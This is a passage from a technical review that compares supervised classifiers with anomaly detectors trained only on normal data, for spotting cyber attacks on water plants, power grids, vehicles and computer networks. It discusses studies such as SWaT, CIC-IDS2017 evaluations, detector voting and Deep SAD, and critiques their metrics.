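Among the fully unsupervised detectors tested on SWaT, PCA had an AUROC of 0.92 and the isolation forest had 0.32, which means that the forest usually gave normal samples higher anomaly scores than attacks. A likely reason is that attacks were not rare, making up 19% of the second half of the data. Kampourakis and colleagues also found that SWaT's readings typically fluctuate less under attack. Many nearly identical samples form a dense cluster, and an isolation forest scores them as normal because it needs many cuts to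 separate them.

A classifier can also be trained without any real attacks. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) generated artificial attack samples with JSMA, a technique that changes the few inputs with the most influence on a model's output. The study trained three kinds of classifier on these samples and tested them on SWaT's 36 real attacks.

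A single decision tree scored 90% on average and gradient-boosted trees scored 95%. If these scores are accuracies, as the discussion around them suggests, the single tree did only slightly better than a program that never raised an alarm, which would be right about 88% of the time on this recording. The boosted trees did better than the single tree on both attack and normal samples, so training on artificial attacks does seem to help a classifier recognise real ones. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2018 with altered control programs. Neither result shows that such a classifier beats a detector trained only on normal data. On SWaT it would have to beat GeCo, which detected 31 of the 36 attacks with four false alarms.

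### Power grids

*Data4Cyber*, published in November 2026, tested both kinds of detector on recordings from a laboratory power grid with a solar inverter, a battery and two adjustable loads. The recordings cover one normal run and six runs with different attacks, each about half an hour long. The researchers trained seven normal-only detectors on the normal run. They trained five classifiers on part of the labelled data and tested them on blocks of time held back from training. The last row of the table is calculated for a program that sounds the alarm at every moment of the classifiers' test.

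| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo, normal-only | 52% | 11% | 0.65 |
| Range check, normal-only | 59% | 47% | 0.62 |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 79% | 48% | 0.81 |
| SVM classifier | 82% | 99% | 0.77 |
| Random forest classifier | 80% | 86% | 0.77 |
| Decision tree classifier | 67% | 92% | 0.69 |
| Extra trees classifier | 61% | 87% | 0.65 |
| Permanent alarm | 100% | 100% | 0.86 |

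Four of the five classifiers flagged normal samples more often than attack samples. Their F1 scores were fairly high only because about three quarters of the test samples were attacks, and flagging every sample would have scored higher than all five. They performed this poorly even though the researchers withheld no attack types from training. The classifiers scored much better when the researchers split neighbouring seconds between training and test data instead of testing on later blocks. They had probably learned the conditions of each run, such as the load, which had changed by the later blocks.

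GeCo performs best here, but not well enough to be useful. Its false positive rate of 11% means about 9,600 wrongly flagged seconds a day. The true rate may be higher, because the test of the normal-only detectors included the run they had trained on. If GeCo raised no false alarms during that run, its rate on the normal parts of the other six was about 17%. These detectors also had only half an hour of normal operation to learn from, so the experiment is better evidence of how badly detectors do with short recordings than of what they could achieve on a grid with a year of data.

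Of the six attacks, those that sent direct commands to the solar inverter or the battery were fairly subtle, because the response stayed local and looked much like normal variation. Attacks that falsified several measurements at once were more obvious, because the battery's reported charge drifted away from a reference reading.

The sixth attack falsified the electricity price. The grid's controller sets the battery's power by blending two goals:

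command = α × price-driven power + (1 − α) × power that balances the household

Suppose α is 0.5, surplus solar power calls for charging at 4 kW, and a false high price calls for discharging at 6 kW. The controller then discharges the battery at 1 kW. It has followed its rule, and every measurement except the price is true. A detector that has learned this rule perfectly would miss the attack unless it had a second source for the price.

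On transmission grids, operators already have a check of this sort. Their software estimates the state of the grid from many measurements and rejects readings that don't fit. El Mrabet and Ranganathan (2026), in *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system*, describe how an attacker who knows the grid's layout can get past it. In the simplified linear model, the measurements z depend on the state x through a known matrix H, with some noise e:

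z = Hx + e

If an attacker adds Hc to the measurements, for any vector c, they become H(x + c) + e. These fit the false state x + c exactly as well as the original measurements fitted the true state x, so the residuals do not change. For example, if two lines bring 60 and 40 MW into a junction and a third carries away 100 MW, an attacker can report 70, 40 and 110 MW instead. The reported inflow still equals the reported outflow, so the check passes.

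Real grids are not linear, so an attacker who plans with the linear model is more likely to leave errors that set off the check. To avoid those errors, the attacker needs to know the operator's current estimate of the state, which is hard to get. El Mrabet and Ranganathan also cite proposals for attacks that need little or no knowledge of the grid's layout.

A normal-only detector may still catch false but consistent measurements if the state they describe is unusual, for example because that junction never carries 110 MW at night. If the grid is often in that state, neither kind of detector can find the attack from a single set of these measurements. A detector would have to notice an implausible jump from the previous state, or use a measurement that the attacker doesn't control.

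Attackers can also target the GPS time that modern grid sensors stamp on their readings. El Mrabet and Ranganathan describe an experiment in which a fake GPS signal shifted that time by a few microseconds, enough to push the sensor's error beyond the permitted limit. The researchers showed that such manipulation could cause a plant to trip.

### Vehicles

The choice between training on normal data alone and training on labelled attacks also arises for vehicles, which operate under less regular conditions. *Behaviour-based anomaly detection of cyber-physical attacks on a robotic vehicle* (2016) describes a detector that monitors data from the vehicle's sensors, networks and processors, after first learning from a period without attacks. Other researchers have trained decision trees on labelled attacks against small robotic vehicles, including denial of service, injected commands and malware.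 Both approaches were feasible on a test vehicle, but this does not show how well either would detect a type of attack missing from its training data.

The SWaT figures are a poor guide to how well these detectors would work on vehicles. A water plant repeats much the same cycle all day, while a vehicle turns, brakes, climbs and carries different loads. Unusually high motor current may mean that the vehicle is under attack or that it is going uphill. A normal-only detector trained on a level laboratory floor would probably raise false alarms on the first slope, and a classifier trained on attacks recorded there might mistake the slope for one of them.

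Messages between a vehicle's computers may well be more regular than its movements, as messages were on the gas pipeline. It would make sense to test detectors on each kind of data separately, and to hold back whole journeys on unfamiliar routes instead of random seconds from familiar ones.

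## Test results from computer-network traffic

The largest direct comparisons between attack classifiers and detectors that need no attack labels use traffic from ordinary computer networks, where researchers can stage and record attacks far more cheaply than in a plant. Each sample is usually a flow, a list of numbers that summarises one connection between two computers, such as its duration and the number and size of packets in each direction.

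Across the studies, classifiers lose recall on attack types absent from training, but the results conflict on whether detectors trained without attack labels do better on those attacks.

### An early comparison

In *Learning intrusion detection*, Laskov, Düssel and colleagues (2005) compared seven supervised and four unsupervised methods on the KDD Cup 1999 data, a collection of recorded connections. About 80% of these connections are attacks, so the researchers drew samples of 2,000 connections with 5% attacks and a balanced mix of attack types. The supervised methods trained on 22 attack types. One test contained the same types, and another contained 17 new ones from a recording made a year later.

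The best method on known attacks, a decision tree, reached 95% recall at a 1% false positive rate. All seven supervised methods did much worse on new attacks. The support vector machine held up best, followed by a nearest-neighbour classifier, the supervised method most similar to the unsupervised ones. The unsupervised methods did about equally well in both tests, which put them far behind the supervised methods on known attacks but about level with them on new ones. Laskov and colleagues concluded that unsupervised methods are the practical choice where new attacks are likely, since they save the work of labelling.

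The design makes the size of the classifiers' loss uncertain. The normal traffic in the second test also came from the later recording, so changes in normal traffic may account for part of the loss. On the other hand, some new attacks were closely related to old ones, which may have made the loss smaller. SAINT, for example, is a scanning program based on SATAN, one of the 22 known types. The unsupervised methods also had some help from labels, because the researchers used labelled validation data to choose the methods' settings.

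### Forty-seven algorithms on eleven datasets

In *Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?* (2023), Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, testing 14 supervised and 33 unsupervised algorithms on 11 public datasets. They removed addresses, port numbers and timestamps so that no algorithm could score well by memorising which machine the attacks came from. They then created 58 variants of the training data, each with one attack category removed, and left the test data unchanged. The experiment took about six weeks of continuous computing.

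The table gives averages over the 58 variants and the 11 complete training sets.

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall, all attacks | Recall, unknown attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 94.8% | 82% | 38% |
| Random forest | 94.5% | 74% | 35% |
| Single decision tree | 93.5% | 73% | 40% |
| AutoGluon (neural network) | 90.1% | 70% | 36% |
| FastABOD ensemble, unsupervised | 90.8% | 76% | 65% |
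| FastABOD alone, unsupervised | 85.3% | 65% | 64% |
| Isolation forest, unsupervised | 87.6% | 63% | 55% |

FastABOD is a faster version of the angle-based detector ABOD. The ensemble combines the votes of many copies of FastABOD, each trained on a small part of the data. Combining them raised accuracy by more than five points but recall on unknown attacks by only one point, so the ensemble's main benefit is fewer mistakes on normal traffic and known attacks.

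The unsupervised algorithms trained on unlabelled data that included every attack category except the one withheld, so none was a normal-only detector in this report's sense. In one dataset attacks made up 80% of all samples, so an unsupervised algorithm could have trained mostly on attacks. Including attacks in training probably hurt recall on those known attacks more than on the withheld ones. Training the unsupervised algorithms only on normal traffic might therefore have narrowed XGBoost's lead on known attacks.

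Zoppi and colleagues also used labels to choose the settings. They picked those with the highest Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guessing, and that can't be computed without labels. They ran the unsupervised algorithms in a program called RELOAD, which hides labels from the algorithms during training but uses them to compare settings and the rules that turn scores into alarms (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, *Evaluation of Anomaly Detection algorithms made easy with RELOAD*).

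The FastABOD ensemble did better than XGBoost when unknown attacks made up more than about 10% of the test samples. XGBoost missed 27 more of every 100 unknown attack samples than the ensemble did. If it made three fewer mistakes per 100 on all other samples, then in a test of 1,000 samples with 100 unknown attacks, it would make 27 more mistakes on the unknown attacks and 27 fewer on the other 900, so the two detectors would make the same number of mistakes overall.

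The 10% tipping point is a share of all samples, including normal ones, so at a plant it would mean 2.4 hours of unknown attack every day. It also depends on counting a missed attack sample and a false alarm as equally bad, which few operators would do. It is therefore a poor guide to choosing a detector, and the separate recall figures are more useful.

Zoppi and colleagues also compared the best supervised with the best unsupervised algorithm in each of the 69 training conditions, and the unsupervised one nearly always had higher recall on unknown attacks. But they chose the best algorithms by their test results, from 33 unsupervised candidates and only 14 supervised ones. They also didn't compare the algorithms at a common false positive rate, and an algorithm that flags more traffic of every kind tends to have higher recall. The averages in the table avoid the selection problem, but they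 don't correct for differences in false positive rate.

### A classifier against an autoencoder

In *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection*, Rasyidi, Alhussein and colleagues (2025) compared normal-only detectors (autoencoders trained on normal traffic alone) with a classifier. To make the comparison fair, they built the classifier from the same encoder and added one output. They left one attack type at a time out of the classifier's training data, then tested both detectors on normal traffic and that attack. The figures after ± show how much the AUROC varied.

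| Dataset | Classifier, all types in training | Classifier, type withheld | Autoencoder, same attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.972 | 0.935 ± 0.067 | 0.833 ± 0.165 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.883 | 0.760 ± 0.271 | 0.945 ± 0.047 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.999 | 0.850 ± 0.194 | 0.846 ± 0.138 |

The classifier did better than unsupervised detection on withheld attacks in one dataset, worse in another and equally well in the third. This is weaker support for unsupervised detection than the paper's summary suggests. The classifier scored low on NSL-KDD even before the researchers withheld any attacks, probably because the standard test set of NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of the KDD Cup data, already contains attack types that are missing from the training set.

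The paper's main subject is autoencoders with a simulated quantum layer. On withheld attacks, these scored at most 0.012 higher than the ordinary autoencoder, far less than the variation between attacks.

### Six withheld families at a fixed false positive rate

Zaro compared classifiers with detectors trained only on normal traffic, using a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and setting the false positive rate to 1% for all of them. His flows have 82 features, and he removed addresses, ports and timestamps, as Zoppi and colleagues had done. When all six attack families were in the training data, all four classifiers caught at least 99.9% of attack flows. He regards this result as an upper limit, because nearly identical flows from the same attack ended up in both the training and the test data.

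The table shows recall on each family after he withheld it from the classifiers.

| Family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest, normal-only | Autoencoder, normal-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
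| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **76.2%** | **40.2%** | **25.8%** | **22.8%** | **10.5%** | **4.6%** |

The botnet and web rows are based on only 221 and 32 test flows per run, and Zaro draws no conclusions from them. Leaving them out changes the averages only slightly. The random forest's average stays at 76%, and XGBoost's rises to 53%.

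Even the intended false-alarm rate of 1% is high. The cleaned recording contains 1.43 million normal flows over five days, so 1% comes to about 2,900 false alarms a day. A stricter threshold could only lower recall on the withheld families further.

Zaro also tried a simple form of open-set recognition. He trained the two tree-based classifiers to name the attack family, and had them raise an alarm if they predicted any attack family or predicted "normal" with low confidence. Average recall on withheld families fell from 76.2% to 67.0% for the random forest and rose from 40.2% to 52.7% for XGBoost. Nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from botnets, which had only 221 test flows, so this is not good evidence that the method helps.

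Zaro repeated the main experiment on a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three classifiers and three seeds. Average recall on withheld attack families was 83.3% for the random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the convolutional network. XGBoost caught all the withheld password guessing in this dataset, but only 4.2% in the first. A result for one attack family on one network may therefore not hold for an attack of the same name on another. He did not test the normal-only detectors on the second dataset.

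### Altered attacks are poor stand-ins for new ones

Real examples of new attacks are scarce, so some researchers slightly alter known ones as substitutes. Zaro had planned to do this too. He added attack families withheld from training only to check that the altered attacks behaved like new ones, but found that they did not.

He changed only the 42 features that an attacker could influence, such as the size and timing of the attacker's packets, and left the victim's replies unchanged. In the main tests, the largest permitted change roughly doubled a typical feature. Some methods chose changes at random, others followed a neural network's gradient, and others repeatedly queried the detector and kept the changes that lowered its score. The table gives each classifier's lowest recall under any of these methods.

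| Classifier | Known attacks | Altered known attacks | Withheld families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

Treating the altered attacks as new ones would have overestimated recall on withheld attacks by 24 to 72 percentage points. It would also have hidden the difference between the two tree-based classifiers, which did equally well on altered attacks although one caught nearly twice as many withheld attacks.

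For the tree-based classifiers, Zaro ran an exact search over every permitted combination of changes to the attacks. At the same limit, at least 99.8% of the tested attack flows had no alteration that would escape detection. This largely rules out the possibility that a cleverer method of altering attacks would have exposed a weakness in these classifiers. He suspects, but did not check, that the trees rely heavily on the victim's replies, which the attacker cannot alter directly.

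Another objection is that many of the altered flows were impossible. In most of them, at least one quantity was inconsistent with others. For example, the bytes per second might not match the total bytes and the duration. Zaro recomputed these quantities after every change and repeated the tests, with nearly the same result. This still does not prove that real packets could produce every altered flow.

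Larger changes did sharply reduce the neural networks' recall. When a typical feature could change about fivefold, it fell to 18.7% for the convolutional network and 66.7% for the transformer. This still measures how far an attacker can alter a known attack, not how well the networks detect a new one. Blending flows from two known families did not imitate new attacks well either, since recall on the blends was between 71% and 95%.

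In the example tank, a decision tree that flags every level above 80 cm catches attack A's reading of 120 cm and any slightly altered copy, such as 110 or 130 cm. Testing the tree on a thousand such copies would give 100% recall but would not show whether it catches attack B, which reports 60 cm.

Altered attacks may still be useful for training. On SWaT, classifiers trained on artificial attacks caught real ones, but the researchers established this by testing on the real attacks.

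### Why the normal-only detectors caught so little

Zaro's two normal-only detectors had very low recall but respectable AUROCs of 0.88 for the isolation forest and 0.90 for the autoencoder. He attributes this to the long tail of unusual but harmless flows in normal traffic. To catch an attack at a false positive rate of 1%, a normal-only detector has to score it as more anomalous than 99% of normal flows. On distributed denial-of-service attacks, the isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.883 and a recall of 0.0%.

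The features probably contribute to the problem. Each flow record describes one connection, and in a flood or a password-guessing attack, each connection may look like an ordinary visit or failed login. The sheer number of connections reveals the attack, but a detector that judges each flow separately cannot measure it. Port scans were the only attack family that a detector trained only on normal traffic caught more often than any classifier did, possibly because their connections tend to end almost at once. Counting each machine's connections per minute would help both kinds of detector.

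The results also depend on which detectors Zaro tested. Isolation forests suit unsorted data better than clean recordings, and he tested neither a one-class SVM nor LOF. His results show that training on normal traffic alone does not guarantee that a detector will catch new attacks, but they do not show how well the best normal-only detector would do.

### Why the studies disagree

In *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic*, Xu and Liu (2025) reached the opposite conclusion to Zaro's, using the original version of the dataset rather than the corrected version Zaro used. They withheld two slow denial-of-service attacks (slowloris and Slowhttptest) and a botnet from training. The recall and false positive rates below come from their counts of correct and incorrect verdicts.

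| Detector | Recall, known attacks | Recall, withheld attacks | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 99% | 18% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional network | 99% | 20% | 1.8% |
| One-class SVM, normal-only | 46% | 65% | 6.8% |
| LOF, normal-only | 73% | 38% | 17% |

Xu and Liu report a recall of 84% for LOF on withheld attacks, but according to their counts, 84% is the share of normal traffic that LOF correctly let through.

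The one-class SVM caught more than three times as many withheld attack flows as either classifier, but its false positive rate was more than 20 times that of the plain network. It wrongly flagged 31,113 normal flows in Xu and Liu's test, which included about one day's worth of normal traffic. Allowing the plain network the same false positive rate would narrow the gap in recall by an unknown amount. If the network flagged extra flows at random until it reached the SVM's rate of 6.8%, its recall on the withheld attacks would rise to about 23%. Lowering its threshold should raise recall further than that, but Xu and Liu did not try it.

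Recall can be misleading in the same way for a classifier. In *Jev-IDS* (2026), a random forest trained on very few labelled examples caught every sample of the novel attacks, but four in ten of its alarms across the whole test were false.

The choice of withheld attacks also favoured the one-class SVM. It caught 95% of Slowhttptest flows and 57% of slowloris flows, but only 4% of the botnet's. Xu and Liu left port scans and password guessing against SSH, a remote-login service, in the classifiers' training data. The SVM caught about 1% of the port scans and 0.1% of the password guessing. All of these attacks were equally new to the SVM, so if Xu and Liu had withheld port scans and password guessing instead, its recall on "unknown" attacks would have been close to zero.

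This problem is worse when a study withholds only a few attack types from training. Wilkie and colleagues found that detectors trained only on normal traffic beat a plain neural classifier on unknown attacks on average. But they withheld only two types, and the classifier's AUROC was 0.07 on one and 0.996 on the other.

Detection also depends on the type of classifier. Xu and Liu tested only neural networks, which were the weakest classifiers on withheld attacks in Zaro's tests. His random forest caught about three times as many of these attacks as the neural networks did. But in Zoppi and colleagues' averages, the random forest did no better on unknown attacks than the best neural network.

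Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Rasyidi and colleagues' autoencoder tied with their classifier on CIC-IDS2017, at an AUROC of about 0.85. Zaro's autoencoder had a higher AUROC on the corrected data but caught only 4.6% of attack flows. His random forest and XGBoost had almost the same average AUROC on withheld families, 0.963 and 0.966, but their recall was 76% and 40%. Detectors with similar AUROCs can therefore perform very differently for an operator.

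The datasets also differ in their features. The KDD Cup data include counts of recent connections to the same machine, which reveal floods and scans directly. This may partly explain why the autoencoder did so much better on NSL-KDD than on the other two datasets.

| Study | Training data of the detectors without attack labels | Measure | Better on unknown attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laskov and colleagues | Unlabelled mixture with 5% attacks | Recall at false positive rates up to 10% | About equal |
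| Zoppi and colleagues | Unlabelled mixture, withheld type removed | Recall, no common false positive rate | Unsupervised |
| Rasyidi and colleagues | Normal traffic | AUROC | Depends on the dataset |
| Xu and Liu | Normal traffic | Recall at rates from 0.3% to 17% | One-class SVM |
| Zaro | Normal traffic | Recall at a rate of 1% | Classifiers |

Zaro's comparison is the most useful for an operator because it fixes the false positive rate and reports each attack family separately. Detectors trained only on normal traffic did worse in it than in the other comparisons. The wins for detectors without attack labels in the other studies may be evidence in their favour, but none shows an advantage at a false positive rate that a control room could accept.

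### What carries over to physical systems

Classifiers will very likely lose recall on new attacks in safety-critical systems too. They did so in all of these studies and on the gas pipeline, and the loss follows from how they train. These results can't predict the size of the loss, since within a single dataset classifiers lost anywhere from none to nearly all of their recall.

The normal-only detectors' poor results are less likely to carry over to safety-critical systems, because normal traffic on an office network is so varied. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) notes that the usual datasets group email, browsing, streaming and downloads into one normal class, and asks whether attacks could hide in the gaps between them. A water plant does fewer things and repeats them. On SWaT, GeCo caught 79% of attack samples at a false positive rate of about 0.6%, far more than either of Zaro's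 normal-only detectors caught at 1%. That advantage lasts only while the plant's normal operation stays the same.

In a physical process, each reading also depends on the one before it, so small errors can add up until they trigger an alarm, as they do for attack C. A detector that scores each network flow separately cannot accumulate errors in this way.

The network results apply more directly to a plant's office computers than to its control system. A detector that works well on tank levels may be nearly useless on email and web traffic, so an engineer who monitors both should test it separately on each and set a separate threshold for each.

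## Using a few attack examples without depending on them

A plant with a few recorded or staged attacks can use them without relying on a plain attack classifier. Engineers can run a classifier beside a detector trained only on normal data, add the known attacks to that detector's training as counterexamples, use a classifier that can label an input "none of the known classes", or train a classifier on labels produced by a normal-only detector. All four methods are meant to keep a classifier's accuracy on known attacks while still detecting unfamiliar ones.

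### Merging two alarm streams

Running two detectors side by side needs no new training method. The engineer only has to choose whether to raise an alarm when either detector flags a sample or only when both do. If the detectors' verdicts are independent and their recalls are R₁ and R₂, the merged recall is

either: 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)

both: R₁ × R₂

The same formulas apply to false positive rates. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of known attack samples but only 10% of unknown ones, and a normal-only detector catches 70% of each. The last column is based on one decision per second.

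| | Recall, known | Recall, unknown | False positive rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 95% | 10% | 0.1% | 86 |
| Normal-only detector | 70% | 70% | 0.5% | 432 |
| Either | 98.5% | 73% | 0.6% | 518 |
| Both | 66.5% | 7% | 0.0005% | 0.4 |

The "either" rule keeps the normal-only detector's recall on unknown attacks, but its false alarm rate is nearly the sum of the two detectors' rates. The "both" rule almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses even more unknown attacks than the classifier does alone, so it is a poor way to combine these two kinds of detector. It makes more sense for two normal-only detectors that work differently, since each can catch unknown attacks by itself.

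Assuming independence is also optimistic, because maintenance or a failing sensor may set off both detectors at once. If their false alarms are not independent, the "both" rule's false positive rate could be as high as 0.1%, or 86 false alarms a day instead of 0.4. The engineer should count the merged alarms on held-back normal data instead of multiplying the two rates.

A fair comparison also holds the pair to the same total false-alarm rate as a single detector. If the plant tolerates a rate of 0.5%, a classifier that uses 0.1% leaves 0.4% for the normal-only detector, which then catches slightly fewer attacks. To make up for this, the classifier has to catch attacks that the normal-only detector misses. On the example tank, a cumulative-sum detector already catches attack A at once, so a classifier trained on A would add no detections, although it could identify the attack for the operator.

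### Votes among industrial detectors

In *One IDS is not Enough! Exploring Ensemble Learning for Industrial Intrusion Detection*, Wolsing, Kus and colleagues (2023) combined eight detectors trained only on normal data. Four were SIMPLE's checks, and the others were Invariant, TABOR, PASAD and a neural forecaster. Together they caught 33 of SWaT's 36 attacks. Invariant caught the most attacks of any single detector, 30, but raised 217 false alarms.

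The researchers tried fixed voting rules, which need no attack labels. They also tried a weighted vote, which raises an alarm when

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₈v₈ ≥ t

where v is 1 for a detector that is raising an alarm and 0 otherwise. They chose the weights w and the threshold t to maximise a version of F1 on the attack recording itself, so this result shows what weighting could achieve at best. Each cell gives the number of attacks caught, then the number of false alarms.

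| Rule | Original alarms | Cleaned alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector | 33, 160 | 32, 40 |
| At least two | 30, 68 | 29, 15 |
| At least three | 26, 60 | 25, 7 |
| At least four | 17, 34 | 16, 6 |
| All eight | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Weights tuned on the attacks | 29, 11 | 28, 6 |
| Range check alone | 23, 9 | 24, 1 |
| Gradient alone | 25, 64 | 26, 2 |

With the original alarms, the tuned weights beat every fixed vote by a wide margin, but some of the weights would be hard to justify to an operator. PASAD's weight was −0.91, so an alarm from PASAD could cancel another detector's alarm. That may suit PASAD's mistakes on this recording, but there is little reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

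For the last column, the researchers extended each alarm from the range check and Gradient by a minute, and dropped Invariant's alarms lasting ten seconds or less and TABOR's one-second alarms. This closed much of the gap between fixed votes and tuned weights. It also improved single detectors so much that Gradient alone beat the three-vote rule, so much of the benefit came from correcting each detector's alarms, and less from voting. The researchers chose these corrections after comparing the alarms with the attacks, so attack labels had some influence even on the fixed votes.

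GeCo alone caught 31 attacks with four false alarms, though under a somewhat more lenient count. It seems better to start with one good detector and add others only for attacks it misses.

A plant without attack labels could also borrow the combination rule from another plant and train the eight detectors on its own normal data. After training on SWaT's attacks, logistic regression, a classifier that learns a weighted sum, caught 9 of WADI's 14 attacks with one false alarm, while the four-vote rule caught 7 with two false alarms. A small neural network trained on WADI's attacks caught 27 of SWaT's 36 attacks but raised 18 false alarms, while the three-vote rule caught 25 and raised 7. Borrowing a rule is no safer than using a simple vote, even between two water testbeds at the same university.

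### Pushing known attacks away from normal operation

Attack labels can also enter the training of the normal-only detector itself. Deep SAD, introduced by Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019) in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extends a normal-only method called Deep SVDD. Deep SVDD trains a neural network φ to map normal observations close to a fixed point c, and the distance from c is the anomaly score. Deep SAD adds a penalty for known attacks that land near c:

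minimise [Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + η Σ 1/‖φ(aⱼ) − c‖²] / (n + m)

Here the xᵢ are n unlabelled observations, most of them presumably normal, the aⱼ are m labelled attacks, and η sets the balance between the two sums. The full loss also has a term for observations confirmed as normal and a penalty on large network weights.

An attack at distance 0.5 from c adds 4 to the second sum, one at distance 2 adds 0.25, and one at distance 10 adds 0.01. Training therefore moves attacks near c strongly outward and has almost no effect on those already far away. The researchers also tried subtracting the squared distance, but that loss has no lower limit and training diverged.

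Training takes four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on the data and keep its encoder as φ.
2. Run the training data through φ, leaving out the labelled attacks, and take the average output as c.
3. Keep c fixed and adjust φ in small steps to reduce the loss.
4. Score new observations by their distance from c, and set the threshold on held-back normal data.

The loss does not require attacks to resemble each other. An observation counts as abnormal unless the network maps it close to c, whether or not it looks like a known attack.

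Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues tested this on images from ten classes. They treated one class as normal, labelled examples from another as anomalies, and tested on all nine anomalous classes, eight of which were new to the detector. The table gives the average AUROC when labelled anomalies made up 5% of the training data.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
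| Deep SVDD, no labels | 0.928 | 0.892 | 0.609 |
| Deep SAD | 0.967 | 0.905 | 0.779 |
| Plain classifier | 0.945 | 0.768 | 0.635 |

Labels helped Deep SAD on all three datasets, while the classifier did worse than the label-free method on the clothing dataset. The evidence for Deep SAD is weaker on data that resemble sensor readings. A one-class SVM without labels beat it on four of six small tabular datasets, although the researchers had chosen the SVM's settings using part of the test data.

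They also found that detection improved as the labelled anomalies became more varied. But *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (2023) retested Deep SAD and found that it did worse than originally reported when the anomalies came from several classes.

### How labelled attacks can hide other attacks

The main objection to using a few labelled attacks is that they can make a detector worse at finding other attacks. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured this effect on recordings of mobile-phone frequencies with four kinds of misuse, two narrowband and two wideband. They trained Deep SVDD on normal recordings alone and Deep SAD on normal recordings plus one labelled attack. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 5%, averaged over 100 runs.

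| Attack | Normal data only | With narrowband (10 ms) labelled | With wideband (clear path) labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband (10 ms) | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Narrowband (5 ms) | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wideband (blocked path) | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband (clear path) | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Training with labelled narrowband examples let the detector find two attacks it had almost always missed, but it then missed half or more of the wideband samples it had previously caught. Labelled wideband examples caused no such loss. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the labelled attack resembles normal data. The narrowband attack is close to normal, so separating the two requires a large change to the anomaly score.

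A simplified example shows how such a change can make the detector miss other attacks. Suppose the score is a² + b², where a and b are two measures that each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in normal operation. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches about 87% of samples from an attack that shifts either measure by 4. Now suppose the labelled attacks affect only a, and training changes the score to 10a² + b². Normal variation in a now produces much higher scores, so the engineer has to raise the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 1%. The detector then catches 92% of samples from attacks that shift a by 4, but only 3% from attacks that shift b by 4.

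The experiments on clothing images gave similar results. With tops as the normal class and shirts as the labelled anomaly, recall on boots fell from 92% to 29%. With sneakers as the labelled anomaly instead, recall on boots rose to 100%, and recall on no other class fell by more than one percentage point. Labelling both shirts and sneakers prevented the loss on boots, but recall on trousers still fell from 32% to 5%.

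Labels may still be worth having overall, since average recall across the four radio attacks rose from 51% to 70% with the narrowband label. But the higher average does little to help an operator whose detector no longer catches an attack it used to catch, and who may not discover the loss because they have no recording of that attack to test it on.

It is better to keep the original detector running beside the retrained one. Under the "either" rule, the pair would catch at least 93% of each radio attack, with a combined false positive rate of up to 10%. To get back to 5%, the engineer would have to tighten both thresholds and lose some recall.

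The source of the labels matters too. Zhong and colleagues note that historical records contain mostly severe or easily recognised failures and often omit subtle, slow ones. If Ye and colleagues' results carry over to plants, training on these obvious examples would do little harm but also little to help find subtle attacks. Staged subtle attacks would help more, but with a greater risk of making the detector worse at finding other kinds of attack. Colelli and colleagues' experiment favoured subtle training attacks, but it could not have revealed this loss because its test attacks differed only in size.

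Another response is to add artificial anomalies of other kinds. *IMPACT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for time series. The method estimates how each training sample affects the error on a validation set. It relabels supposedly normal samples as anomalies if they increase that error, and alters borderline normal samples to create artificial anomalies. The final network has a separate output for unseen anomalies. Zhou and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods, but an engineer would still need real attacks withheld from training to check whether the artificial anomalies resemble anything an intruder might do.

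### Known attacks as a contrast to normal traffic

Wilkie and colleagues published a related method in January 2026, called CLAD, which trained on 11 types of network attack. A neural network turns each flow into a direction z, an arrow of length 1. The distance between two directions is

d(z, z′) = (1 − z · z′)/2

which is 0 if they are the same, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. For each normal flow in a batch of training data, the loss is

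(average of d² over the other normal flows) + (average of (1 − d)² over the known attacks)

If the other normal flows are at distance 0.1 and the attacks are at right angles, the loss is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. Moving the attacks to the opposite side reduces the loss to 0.01. Each comparison starts from a normal flow, so the loss never compares one attack with another. After training, the detector scores a new flow by its angle from the average normal direction.

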